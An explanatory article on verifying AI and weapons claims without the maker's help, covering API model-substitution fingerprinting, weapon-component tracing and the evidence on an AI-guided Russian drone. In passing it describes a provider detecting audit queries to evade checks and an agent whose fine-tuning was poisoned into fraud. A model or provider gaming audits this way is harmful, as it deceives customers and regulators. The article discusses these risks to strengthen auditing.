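# Independent technical forensics: checking AI developers' claims without their cooperation

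## What does it mean to check an AI developer's claim from outside?

Independent technical forensics is the examination of a product by people who do not depend on its maker for access or explanation. In AI, the product may be a chatbot, a chip or a drone. Examiners usually test a claim, such as that a service runs a certain model, that a weapon contains no parts from a certain country, or that a system refuses certain requests. An outside examiner is anyone who tests such a claim without the maker's cooperation, including a customer or a government.

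A company can buy access to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, through a reseller. Its software sends text through an API, the interface to a model running on someone else's computers, and receives text back. Nothing in this exchange proves which model wrote the reply, so a reseller can profit by quietly substituting a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such offers from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. It also identified 187 scientific papers that had used this class of reseller.

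Regulators face the same problem less directly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is "hard to track". One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The report singled out Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. Briefings work for companies that agree to talk, and all three briefed the lawmakers on how they had built the models into their products, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

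### What developers claim

Some claims are about where physical parts came from (their provenance). A drone maker may state that its aircraft contains no foreign processors, or a chip maker may state that it stopped supplying a country in a given year. Many chips have a date code on their casing that shows when they were made. If a chip found in that country was made after the year the maker says it stopped supplying it, either the statement is false or the chip got there some other way.

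Models have provenance too. A trained model consists largely of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but such a release is not fully open source, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains, because it leaves out the training data and the process that produced the weights. Other developers can build on the downloaded model, or they can train their own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. A developer can therefore make claims about a model's identity, such as "this is GPT-5", or about its ancestry, such as "we trained this ourselves".

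The model that another model was built from can come to light by accident. In March 2026 Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, and Cursor confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorized commercial partnership, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. A Cursor executive put the base model's share at about a quarter. eWeek reported this as a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported it as a quarter of the pretraining, the long first stage of training. Outsiders found the link to Kimi themselves,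 but they have only Cursor's word for the base model's share.

Claims about behaviour can't be confirmed by pointing to a part or file. A developer may claim that its model has a capability, such as finding flaws in software. It may also claim a safeguard, meaning a measure to stop the system from causing or assisting harm, such as refusing to help a burglar. Autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding, matters most in weapons. One maker may advertise that its munition picks its own targets, while another insists that a human always does.

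Finally, developers state, or decline to state, how much computation went into a model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a training compute figure as its example of something to verify. It uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring what a system is like, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

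### Teardown, probing and tracing

Teardown means taking a physical product or its software apart to see what it contains. It is the most direct way to test a claim about parts. It can also test a claim about a model's ancestry if the examiner can get the weights, which for an open-weight model only requires downloading them. It can only partly test a claim about autonomy. Finding a camera and a processor fast enough to recognise images shows that a drone could have found a target by itself, but not whether it ever did.

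Black-box probing means learning about a system only from its inputs and outputs. It suits claims about identity, capability and safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this access. Although it is the weakest form of access to a trained model, it yields concrete evidence about the specific system in question, works whatever the internal design, and lets an examiner repeat the questions as often as the budget allows. The paper also calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for a model behind an API. The forum post *the name is not the model* describes a single advertised model name that led to differing systems, with different hidden instructions and safety filters. The test was small (one name, 100 prompts, and 36 of the 100 decisions flipped between runs),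 and its author offers it only as proof that such gaps exist, but one case is enough to disprove a guarantee. Probing shows how a system behaved on the day of the test, and the examiner still has to establish that it was the system sold under the advertised name.

Supply-chain tracing follows a part or product back through its makers, sellers and carriers. Its basic tool is the trace request, a formal question to a maker, seller or government about where an identified item was sent. Tracing can establish how a chip reached a weapon. It is also one of the few ways to assess a developer's computing power, because the developer's chips limit how much it could have computed, provided the examiner has found all of them. States can also use national technical means, such as satellites, to monitor one another without consent. Neither method shows how a model behaves.

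### How much the examiner can reach

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the most developed account of how access affects an investigation. It deals with incidents, where an investigator must establish what happened in a form that will survive challenge. It sorts investigators by their level of access. White-box access means the model's internals and history, including weights and training data. Grey-box access means the records of the model's deployment without the model itself. Black-box access means inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside. The paper then follows four phases of work across the three levels, roughly as below.

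| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, saved training stages, training data, settings, logs | Logs, prompts, document stores, records of the system's actions | Inputs, outputs, timing; more only if the provider agrees |
| Preservation | Digital seals on weights and data; a record of the model's lineage | Dated snapshots of stores and settings that keep changing | Transcripts, times, reported version; the provider may change the model unannounced |
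| Analysis | Linking behaviour to training data, comparing weights, inspecting internal activity | Matching logs, reconstructing an attack, replaying inputs | Probing, output statistics, experiments on a stand-in model |
| Reporting | Detailed causal account that others can reproduce | Probable cause, partial reconstruction | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence |

A hypothetical case shows how the table can be used. A financial advice firm deploys an AI agent from another company. The agent can search a store of documents and carry out transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorized transaction. Someone may have tampered with the examples used in the model's later training (its fine-tuning), planted a false document in the store, or slipped instructions into the agent's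 input. The cause could also be an update to the model or a weakness in the controls on the transaction tool.

The provider, with white-box access, links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm uses its own logs, prompts and document store to show, with medium confidence, that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. The regulator has transcripts and a version label, but the provider has already updated the model, so the regulator builds a stand-in. This shows that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but the regulator's conclusion is the least confident of the three because it cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model was given to read.

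The text a model was processing when it made an error is usually lost once the request ends, unless somebody had arranged to log it. The weights and training data last for years and often explain the most, but they stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. Without it, a regulator has to assume that the model it examined is the one that caused the harm.

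The ranking rests on reasoning and an invented example, and the two researchers say that nobody has yet evaluated the workflow across a body of real investigations. The ranking is convincing for questions of cause. For the simpler question of whether a system does a certain thing, a dated transcript may be enough evidence. The low marks black-box access gets here are therefore compatible with the case for making it the minimum.

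The ranking also measures reach but not motive. In the invented case, the provider makes the high-confidence finding but also has the most to lose, so to the regulator the finding is just another developer's claim. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies have inside access, but their statements are less credible than those of people without a conflict of interest, who often lack that access. They propose that developers give outside auditors access. Such cooperation helps a great deal, but they judge the top two of their four levels of assurance not yet feasible, including the highest, which would let an auditor rule out serious deception.

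Nor does the lack of cooperation always leave an examiner with black-box access. Whoever downloads an open-weight model holds its weights, though seldom its training data. Whoever recovers a crashed drone may hold its software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow for such mixtures and treat their levels as shorthand. (Usage varies, too: for Brundage and colleagues "gray-box" means a partial view into the model, such as the raw scores it gives to candidate words, where Dehghantanha and Homayoun mean the records around it.)

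### Known specimens, custody and false alarms

Most tests of origin or identity compare the suspect item with something whose identity is known. *Reference Sample*, an entry in the forensic lexicon of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as "material from a known source used for comparison purposes". For a suspect chip, that would be a genuine chip. For a suspect API, it is a set of answers from the official service. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing resellers, starts by collecting questions to which the official model gives stable answers, including stable wrong ones. Unlike a stored chip, these answers can go out of date when the developer changes the model, so the examiner has to know when each set was collected.

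That depends partly on chain of custody, the documented record of who held a piece of evidence from recovery to report. NIST's glossary entry *Chain of Custody* calls for recording each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. A gap in the record makes it easy for the developer to claim that somebody swapped the part or edited the transcript. Courts have their own rules for admitting evidence.

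Tests also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tried their identity test on six services they had set up, three honest and three that secretly ran a different model. The test looks for a model fingerprint, a measurable pattern in a model's outputs that helps identify it. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases (its false positive rate) and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false positive rate, 24 honest offers would produce less than one false alarm on average, so 11 failures are very unlikely to be due to chance, assuming the test works as well in the market as it did in the laboratory.

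If a regulator ran the same test on a market where few services cheat, most of the services it flagged would be honest. If 10 services in 1,000 cheat, the test catches nine or ten of them but also flags about 30 of the 990 honest ones, so roughly three accusations in four are false. A flag in such a market is a reason to check the service again with another method.

### Why refuting is easier than confirming

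Suppose a developer says that its model never explains how to pick a certain lock. An examiner can refute the claim with one authentic transcript of the model doing so, but cannot prove it with a thousand refusals, because "never" covers every request that anyone might make. If the claim is about a rate, 300 tests with no failures let an examiner say with about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. This holds only if the test requests resemble the ones that matter, and someone trying to get past a safeguard does not pick requests at random.

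Claims about a model's identity are also hard to check because a different model can score about as well on some tests. One reseller in the study by Zhang and colleagues sold a model as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the fingerprint pointed to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score within two percentage points of each other on a set of hard science questions, but 11 points apart on competition mathematics. An examiner who tried only the science questions would have found nothing wrong, and more science questions would not have helped much. A dishonest provider that recognises test questions could also send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this risk for tests whose queries are easy to spot. Even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks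 if the system changes, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

A contradictory finding refutes a developer's claim only if it is sound and contradicts the claim the developer made. If a reseller's answers differ from the official ones, that refutes "you will get the same results" but does not by itself refute "this is the same model", since different settings or an unstable service could produce the difference. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they say that even such a match supports the conclusion without proving it.

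Some claims are easier to prove than to disprove. One genuine demonstration is enough to show that a system can do something, while repeated failures may only mean that the examiner tested it badly. For example, an outsider can show that a munition can find its own target by observing it do so once under conditions that exclude a human operator, but showing that it can't takes much longer.

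## How do weapons investigators trace a munition whose maker will not help?

Weapons investigators have spent years investigating products whose makers would never answer their questions. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation founded in 2011, examines weapons in war zones and tries to find out how they got there. When a missile comes from North Korea, CAR expects no help from the factory that assembled it, so it relies on the companies that made the electronics inside and the distributors that sold them.

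### From wreckage to database

Teams from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) inspect weapons that security forces have recovered, that fighters have surrendered or hidden, or that armed groups still hold. They photograph every item, record the date and place of the inspection, and interview the people who have it. According to CAR's *Field Work*, the teams do not work undercover, and they do not base cases on pictures from social media because the origin of these pictures is often hard to verify. The pictures also tend not to show the markings inside a device, which investigators need to trace it.

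The team then enters the markings in iTrace, CAR's database. Many traces elsewhere have failed at this step. For a 2009 study, the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, reviewed the records of about 28,000 weapons from three United Nations collection programmes and found 75% of them too vague to trace. Burundi's army had listed 348 weapons from former rebels, most of them simply as ordinary Kalashnikovs, and an expert could identify only 40 by model, maker and serial number. The person filling in the form doesn't need to understand the marks, but does need to copy them in full. Police in Kosovo also made many mistakes, such as typing the model name into the box for the serial number, but they copied enough marks for an expert to work out later that one group of misrecorded rifles was Chinese.

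In Ukraine, where CAR has worked with the national authorities since 2018, its teams often see a weapon only some days after the authorities do. Ukrainian forces recovered a Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that destroys itself on its target, on 22 April 2023, and CAR inspected it ten days later (CAR, *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV*, 2023). Only the Ukrainian side can vouch for the drone's custody during those ten days, so a sceptic could suggest that somebody planted a part. That becomes harder to believe as similar parts turn up in more weapons, and as manufacturers' sales records, which Ukraine doesn't control, lead to plausible buyers, but the possibility still weakens any finding that depends on a single wreck.

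### Comparing the wreck with known weapons

On 2 January 2024 a ballistic missile struck Kharkiv, Ukraine. CAR's team examined the rocket motor and tail section. CAR's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) concludes that North Korea made the missile, based on the shape of the actuators that steer it by deflecting its exhaust, the pattern of bolts around the igniter, a handwritten Korean character on a barometer, and the mark "112" on several parts.

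The obvious alternative was the Iskander, a similar Russian missile. CAR had Iskander wreckage to compare, and its tail measured about 95 cm across, against 110 cm for the Kharkiv missile. That ruled out the Iskander but didn't show what the missile was. To identify it, CAR used official North Korean photographs from the factory as part of its reference sample. They show a disc with the same 20 evenly spaced bolts.

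CAR could not tell from the surviving parts whether the missile was a KN-23 or a KN-24, both North Korean models. Nor could it tell whether "112" referred to the February 11 plant, which reportedly assembles these missiles, or to the year 112 of North Korea's Juche calendar, which is 2023. Wreckage from a strike on 18 August 2024 then included the same kind of actuator marked "113", which CAR interpreted as 2024 in *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024). A number taken from a factory's name would not increase with the year, so the later mark largely settled that "112" meant 2023.

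Investigators have also used comparison to detect a change of origin behind an unchanged name. Russia called its Shahed-136s "Geran-2". In November 2022 CAR compared drones used in Ukraine with ones it had documented in the Middle East and, in *Dissecting Iranian Drones Employed by Russia in Ukraine* (2022), concluded that they came from Iran. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reached the same conclusion by matching declassified images with public photographs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Side-by-Side*. But when CAR examined two more Geran-2s in July 2023, their design and key components differed enough for it to conclude that Russia had started making its own version, according to the summaries in CAR's *Ukraine*. Since then investigators have increasingly found drones with features of both the Iranian and Russian versions, and they can't always tell where a given drone was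 assembled.

### From one holder to the next

Once Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has identified a part, it can send a trace request to the manufacturer or to a government that was involved in the transfer. The reply ideally names the next holder, and CAR asks that company the same question. It continues until it finds the point of diversion, where the item left authorised possession. CAR also collects packing lists, bills of lading and cargo manifests, and talks to shippers and financiers, according to its methods page. It traces only a portion of what it finds, partly to avoid overwhelming the companies and governments it writes to.

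In 2024 CAR's teams found components from one EU manufacturer in the navigation systems of three North Korean missiles. The manufacturer's records showed that it had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. One consignment left in December 2017, a month after manufacture, and another in April 2021. CAR then traced the parts documented in March 2024 to three wholesalers in China. One had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009, and Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited it. Another had bought parts later found in both the March and the September wreckage. These details come from a study by CAR and Hayes (2025) in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

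The wholesalers are the last known holders of the parts. CAR infers that somebody took the parts from China to a North Korean missile factory because they were found in a North Korean missile. The trace narrows the search to a few companies, one of which is an obvious place to look because of its cross-border links, but it does not prove which of them knowingly supplied North Korea.

Investigators can trace a weapon by matching its parts to those found in earlier cases. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese component in a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. The component's manufacturer confirmed that it was the same model as a part UN experts had found in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer also helped CAR establish that the components came from one production batch, sent in 2017 to a company in Hong Kong, with a Chinese electronics firm as the supposed end user. CAR did not need information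 from Iran or the people who launched the drones.

CAR and Hayes report that requests about hundreds of supply chains have led to just a handful of large distributors. If one chip maker ignores a letter, another's sales records may therefore lead to the same distributor. Investigators can also use evidence that requires no cooperation, such as commercial trade records. These show that KB Navis, the Russian company behind a satellite-navigation unit in several missiles, stopped buying in Europe immediately after February 2022 and bought much more from a company in China.

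In return for companies' help, CAR withholds their names and obscures some markings in its photographs while it is tracing the parts. That is probably a sensible arrangement, but it means other examiners can't repeat the trace from what CAR publishes. CAR does have internal checks. According to its account of its verification procedure, it reviews each case before sending a request, considers any objections that governments raise within a 28-day period before release, and lets anyone involved contest the published result.

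### How often anyone answers

From 2015 to 2019, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 formal responses, or 40%. CAR's *A Case For Tracing*, which gives these figures, distinguishes responses that supplied everything asked for or more from those that supplied enough to continue the trace and those that supplied nothing useful. Most supplied enough to continue, and 26% led to a request to someone further along the chain. At most, about one request in ten therefore led to another holder. Some of the others may still have succeeded, since a full reply can sometimes settle the matter. Response rates also varied widely, and seven European states answered more than 95% of the time.

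A manufacturer's reply can be useful even when it does not answer the investigators' question. In 2017 CAR traced commercial drones that Islamic State had modified to drop explosives on Iraqi troops. The manufacturer would not share precise sales records, but it disclosed that it had already electronically blocked its drones from flying in Iraq and Syria.

Even a willing company may not have the records. In 30% of attempted traces, CAR could not obtain them because they were destroyed or discarded, had reportedly "expired", or were held by a company or state that no longer existed. The age of the weapons is a large part of the reason. The International Tracing Instrument, a 2005 UN agreement, asks states to keep records of arms transfers for at least 20 years, and 71% of the 2,578 recovered weapons that CAR could date were older than that.

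With electronics, the sales records probably still exist, since a chip in a missile may be only a year or two old, but many components carry no serial number to look up in them. One EU manufacturer, whose signal relay CAR had found in a North Korean missile, explained that it mass-produces such parts without serial numbers and sells them through several distributors for many kinds of civilian equipment. It has no effective way to follow resales, especially online. A chip's markings may therefore lead investigators only to a batch and everyone who bought from it, rather than to one shipment, as a rifle's serial number can.

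CAR's record is still considerably better than that of the UN sanctions panels the Small Arms Survey described in 2009. The panels were sending ad hoc requests to governments and companies, with no comprehensive system for handling them, and states answered only about 30% in 2006 and 2007. The study's model case was Liberia in 2003, where UN investigators noticed many Serbian M70 rifles among the warring factions and sent some of the serial numbers to Belgrade. The Serbian authorities confirmed that a Serbian factory had made the rifles in 2001 and 2002, and matched them to a shipment declared as going to Nigeria. The investigators had already found that the certificate naming Nigeria as the end user was forged and that the arms had gone to Liberia, in breach of a UN embargo. Serbia then revoked the broker's licences. The Small Arms Survey called this "a rare success", but it depended on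 help from the government of the country that made the weapons, and North Korea's customers can count on North Korea's government to stay silent.

The rise from 30% to 40% is modest, and the figures aren't strictly comparable, because CAR wrote to many companies as well as to states. The bigger difference is what happens to the evidence. The Small Arms Survey found no sign that anyone had comprehensively analysed the roughly 330,000 weapons that collection programmes registered between 1998 and 2008. CAR keeps its findings together, so its analysts can match a part from one wreck with a part found in another years later.

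### What the weapons in Ukraine contained

Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine and sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests about them. Ukraine's defence intelligence service had counted 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems by August 2026, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026).

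CAR and Hayes analysed a sample of 3,211 components from Russian weapons. In missiles, 36.2% of the components were Russian, 52.5% were foreign and 11.2% were of unknown origin. In drones, only 7.4% were Russian, 67.7% were foreign and 24.9% were of unknown origin. Even if every unidentified drone component were Russian, the Russian share in drones would be about 32%, still below that in missiles.

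The figures are starker for Shahed-136-pattern drones (the Iranian original and its Russian variants). CAR examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 of them and could attribute more than 1,400 to a brand. All but 15 of those belonged to companies based outside Russia and Iran. Of the 15, nine were Russian and six Iranian. The electronics therefore depended almost entirely on foreign brands, but that doesn't mean foreigners built 99% of the drone. The count gives a voltage regulator the same weight as an engine, and the six Iranian components included engines.

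Ukrainian forces recovered a Kh-69 cruise missile near Kyiv on 28 August 2024. CAR found almost 800 intact components in it and sorted a sample of 466 by year of manufacture. Almost half were Russian. The Russian share was 29% among parts marked 2021, 90% among those marked 2023 and 94% among those marked 2024. Sanctions may well have forced Russia to replace foreign parts with its own, but delivery times could also explain the pattern. Russia assembled this missile between April and June 2024, and a foreign part that has to pass through several intermediaries will usually take longer to arrive than one from a domestic factory. The newest parts in any missile would therefore tend to be domestic even if the manufacturer had not changed its suppliers. Investigators can't separate the two explanations with one missile, but they could with a series assembled in different years if the foreign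 share of parts of the same age fell from one missile to the next.

### Dating a weapon by its newest part

A device can't be older than its newest original part. The Shahed-136 recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a converter, a small circuit that changes one voltage to another, marked as made in China between 9 and 15 January of that year. The drone's makers must therefore have finished assembling it between 9 January and 22 April. At most 103 days passed between the converter's production and the drone's launch by Russian forces against Ukraine.

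The converter was the first component CAR had seen that was made after Russia began using Iranian drones in September 2022. It would have disproved any government claim that Russia was only using up a stock delivered that autumn. Older parts would have been little evidence either way, because components can sit in a warehouse for years, so investigators look for the latest date in a wreck rather than an average.

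The range of possible assembly dates was wider for the Kharkiv missile. CAR's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reports more than 290 foreign components in the missile. About half had readable date codes, and more than three-quarters of those codes fell between 2021 and 2023. CAR concluded from the latest code that the missile could not have been assembled before March 2023. It hit Kharkiv the following January, so North Korea built it and sent it to Russia within about ten months, despite UN sanctions on its missile programme since 2006.

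The inference holds only if the part is genuine, its code has not been falsified, and the part has been in the weapon from the start. If a technician replaced a faulty converter, the code would date the repair. Such a repair is unlikely in a disposable drone but quite possible in a missile that has spent a decade in storage.

### Counterfeits, brands and resale

In its report on the Kharkiv missile, CAR linked 75% of the components to companies incorporated in the United States, but warned that its findings were based on markings and might change once the companies replied. They did change, and CAR has since examined the debris of 11 North Korean missiles and sent manufacturers 147 requests. Of the 81 components it traced, 42 were counterfeit or suspected to be, according to Militarnyi's *More Than Half of Identified Components in North Korean Missiles Counterfeit* (2026). The share was 16%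 in Iranian weapons and about 20% in Russian ones. Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner separately described most parts in Shahed drones as genuine.

Manufacturers recognise fakes by a misdrawn logo, the wrong font, an odd casing, or a date code from before the company existed. They also have an interest in calling a part fake, because they then don't have to explain how it reached North Korea. Militarnyi reproduces a chart in which 38 of 50 responses pointed to confirmed or suspected counterfeits, but many requests went unanswered. If companies are more likely to reply when the part isn't theirs, the true share of fakes among all the components will be lower than 52%. The finding is therefore strong evidence that counterfeits are common in these missiles, though their exact share is less certain.

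*North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* (Sokolin, 2026) describes the result as a sign that sanctions are limiting North Korea's access to original parts. That is plausible, but North Korea may have bought the fakes unknowingly, since obscure resellers sometimes cheat their buyers.

Counterfeit chips make date codes less reliable for some purposes than for others. A forger has good reason to make an old chip look new, but little reason to print a future date. A fake marked January 2023 was therefore probably marked then or later, which means the weapon containing it was probably assembled no earlier than that month. But the date code can't show that the company named on the chip made anything in 2023, or that a genuine product evaded export controls after they took effect.

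Genuine markings can also mislead. Many chip companies design their products but pay factories in other countries to make them, so a chip with an American logo may never have been in the United States. CAR has found the marks of companies headquartered in at least 24 countries or territories, but the components may have been made elsewhere. CAR and Hayes found no evidence that any of these companies had exported missile or drone components directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia since the 2022 invasion. The components usually pass through distributors first. The Kyiv Independent and seven other newsrooms found that an Austrian motion sensor went to a buyer in Hong Kong and later turned up in a Geran-2 in Ukraine. Resale also makes AI chips harder to trace.

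CAR sees only a portion of the wreckage in Ukraine, often in poor condition, so its percentages describe the components it could read and aren't estimates for everything Russia has fired.

### Putting official claims to the test

Claims about where a weapon came from have held up best under this kind of examination, because a few distinctive parts can be enough to identify it. On 9 January 2024, more than 50 foreign ministers declared that Russia had used North Korean missiles in Ukraine. CAR began its inspection the next day, and the physical evidence it found strongly supported their claim. CAR receives money from the European Union and the German foreign ministry, both of which support Ukraine, so its finding deserves some scrutiny. But anyone can check the tail diameter and the bolt pattern in the photographs.

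CAR and Hayes also report that no evidence has come to light that directly supports the claim that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, made the claim at a Senate hearing in May 2022, and politicians in the United States and Europe repeated it widely as a sign that sanctions were working.

The story about salvaged chips was believable because Russian missiles do contain many ordinary commercial components. A marking can't show whether a foreign chip made in 2021 came from a distributor, an old stockpile or a used kitchen appliance. Trade records are more helpful, and they show Russian suppliers buying components through intermediaries in China after the invasion. A missile maker that can order new parts in bulk has little need to salvage used ones, although CAR's partial sample can't rule out that someone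 tried.

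## What has wreckage shown about AI in weapons?

Examiners can identify a missile from its bolt pattern, but they can't tell from a weapon's shape whether it picked its own target. That depends on software, which seldom survives an explosion in readable form. Most claims about autonomous weapons have therefore rested on electronic parts, witness accounts from the ground, or one side's word. In 2026, however, Ukrainian examiners said they had opened the computer of a Russian attack drone and read the files on it.

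The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it. It does so by matching what its sensors detect to a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC's statement appears in Rešlová's case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

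### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone dived toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team interviewed for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Russian operators sent the drone to that gas station, and its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

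Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists the reasons the Ukrainians gave. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition on live video.

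Officials also said that the computer's storage was unencrypted, so examiners could open the files. They described pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of objects developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

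### What reporters saw and what officials told them

Ukrainian officials showed reporters from The New York Times the debris of two Russian drones. The reporters photographed the computers inside and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. The identification is hard to dispute because Nvidia had no reason to want its product in a Russian weapon.

Officials and the experts who worked with them supplied the rest, including where the two drones had come down, the group's radio silence, and the contents of the files. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone. Officials said some of the AI-guided drones had exploded and others had stayed intact, and the two they showed were intact.

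It is also unclear which drone's files the examiners read. Kramer writes of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider places the Jetson computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If the files came from a drone that failed to explode, the claim about the fatal one depends on the assumption that both carried the same software. That assumption is reasonable for drones launched together but weaker for drones launched weeks apart, because developers often change software between tests. Ukraine believes that Russia had been testing the drones over the city since May, so the two could have been launched weeks apart.

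Some of these qualifications soon disappeared. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026). Its AI-generated summary describes the incident as one of the first "confirmed" cases and states that the drone independently selected and struck a gas station. In Kramer's account, people selected the gas station and the drone crashed before reaching its target.

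### From a computer to a choice of target

A computer able to recognise images is only partial evidence that a weapon chose its own target. Several other things must also be true, and each needs its own evidence.

| What has to be true | Evidence that would show it | Evidence in the Molniya case |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon carried a computer fast enough for image recognition | An identified computer | Reporters' photographs, confirmed by Nvidia |
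| The computer ran target-recognition software | The files on it | Officials' account of the files |
| Nobody steered the weapon in flight | No antenna or control cable, no transmissions | Officials' account of the wreckage and the radio silence |
| The software, not preset coordinates, fixed the final target | The program that steers the dive, a flight log, or a hit on something that had moved | Officials' account of the code |
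| The drone that did the damage worked this way | Its own files, or a close match with intact drones from the same attack | Unclear which drone's files examiners read |

The computer alone is weak evidence because it has other uses. The terrain images suggest that the Molniya's Jetson also handled navigation. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes image processing in earlier Molniyas too. In those models, a human operator picks a target and locks onto it. The software then follows a moving, high-contrast patch of the image through the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. It can do this without identifying the object.

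An examiner would therefore expect either version to contain a camera and some kind of image processor. If the officials read the code correctly, it is much better proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the Nvidia computer, which Bondar told Kramer "is the best proof."

The missing antenna is more informative, because an operator needs a link to the drone until they lock onto a target. Some drones use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, but examiners could look for the cable and its spool. Radio silence is weaker evidence because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, although an operator could hardly aim without pictures from the camera. Together these observations make a human pilot unlikely.

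They don't rule out preset coordinates, which drones can follow without any AI. A propane tank doesn't move, so someone with a satellite photograph could have entered its position before launch. The crash doesn't rule out preset coordinates either, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. A hit on a vehicle that arrived after launch would have been far stronger evidence against them. For the Molniya, the argument against preset coordinates therefore depends almost entirely on the code.

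Examiners who find a list of target types still have to show that the program steering the drone acted on what the recognition software found. They could test this by feeding recorded video of tanks to the recovered software and checking whether its steering commands followed them. Other laboratories could repeat the test with a copy of the files.

In July, before Kramer's report, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, inferred that a recovered Molniya drone was autonomous because it had a camera and a computer but no antenna. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip at that time. Nvidia has since identified the computer from photographs. The account of the software still needs a similar outside check.

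### Other weapons with an Nvidia computer

The Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone made by ZALA Aero, contains an Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* draws on public images and information about recovered drones. Its key findings say the computer enables the drone to seek and track objects autonomously, alone or in groups, but the report later calls the drone's AI capabilities "purported" and describes a ground operator who controls the drone.

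Ukrainian technical specialists who discussed footage of a Lancet strike with Bondar thought the flight path looked more like human steering than an algorithm. But a Lancet operator told an interviewer that for the final approach he could switch on an aid called "Ira", which then "takes over and does the job". Both accounts may be right about different flights. Switching on the aid would leave no trace in the hardware, so an examiner would need a log to tell whether it was used.

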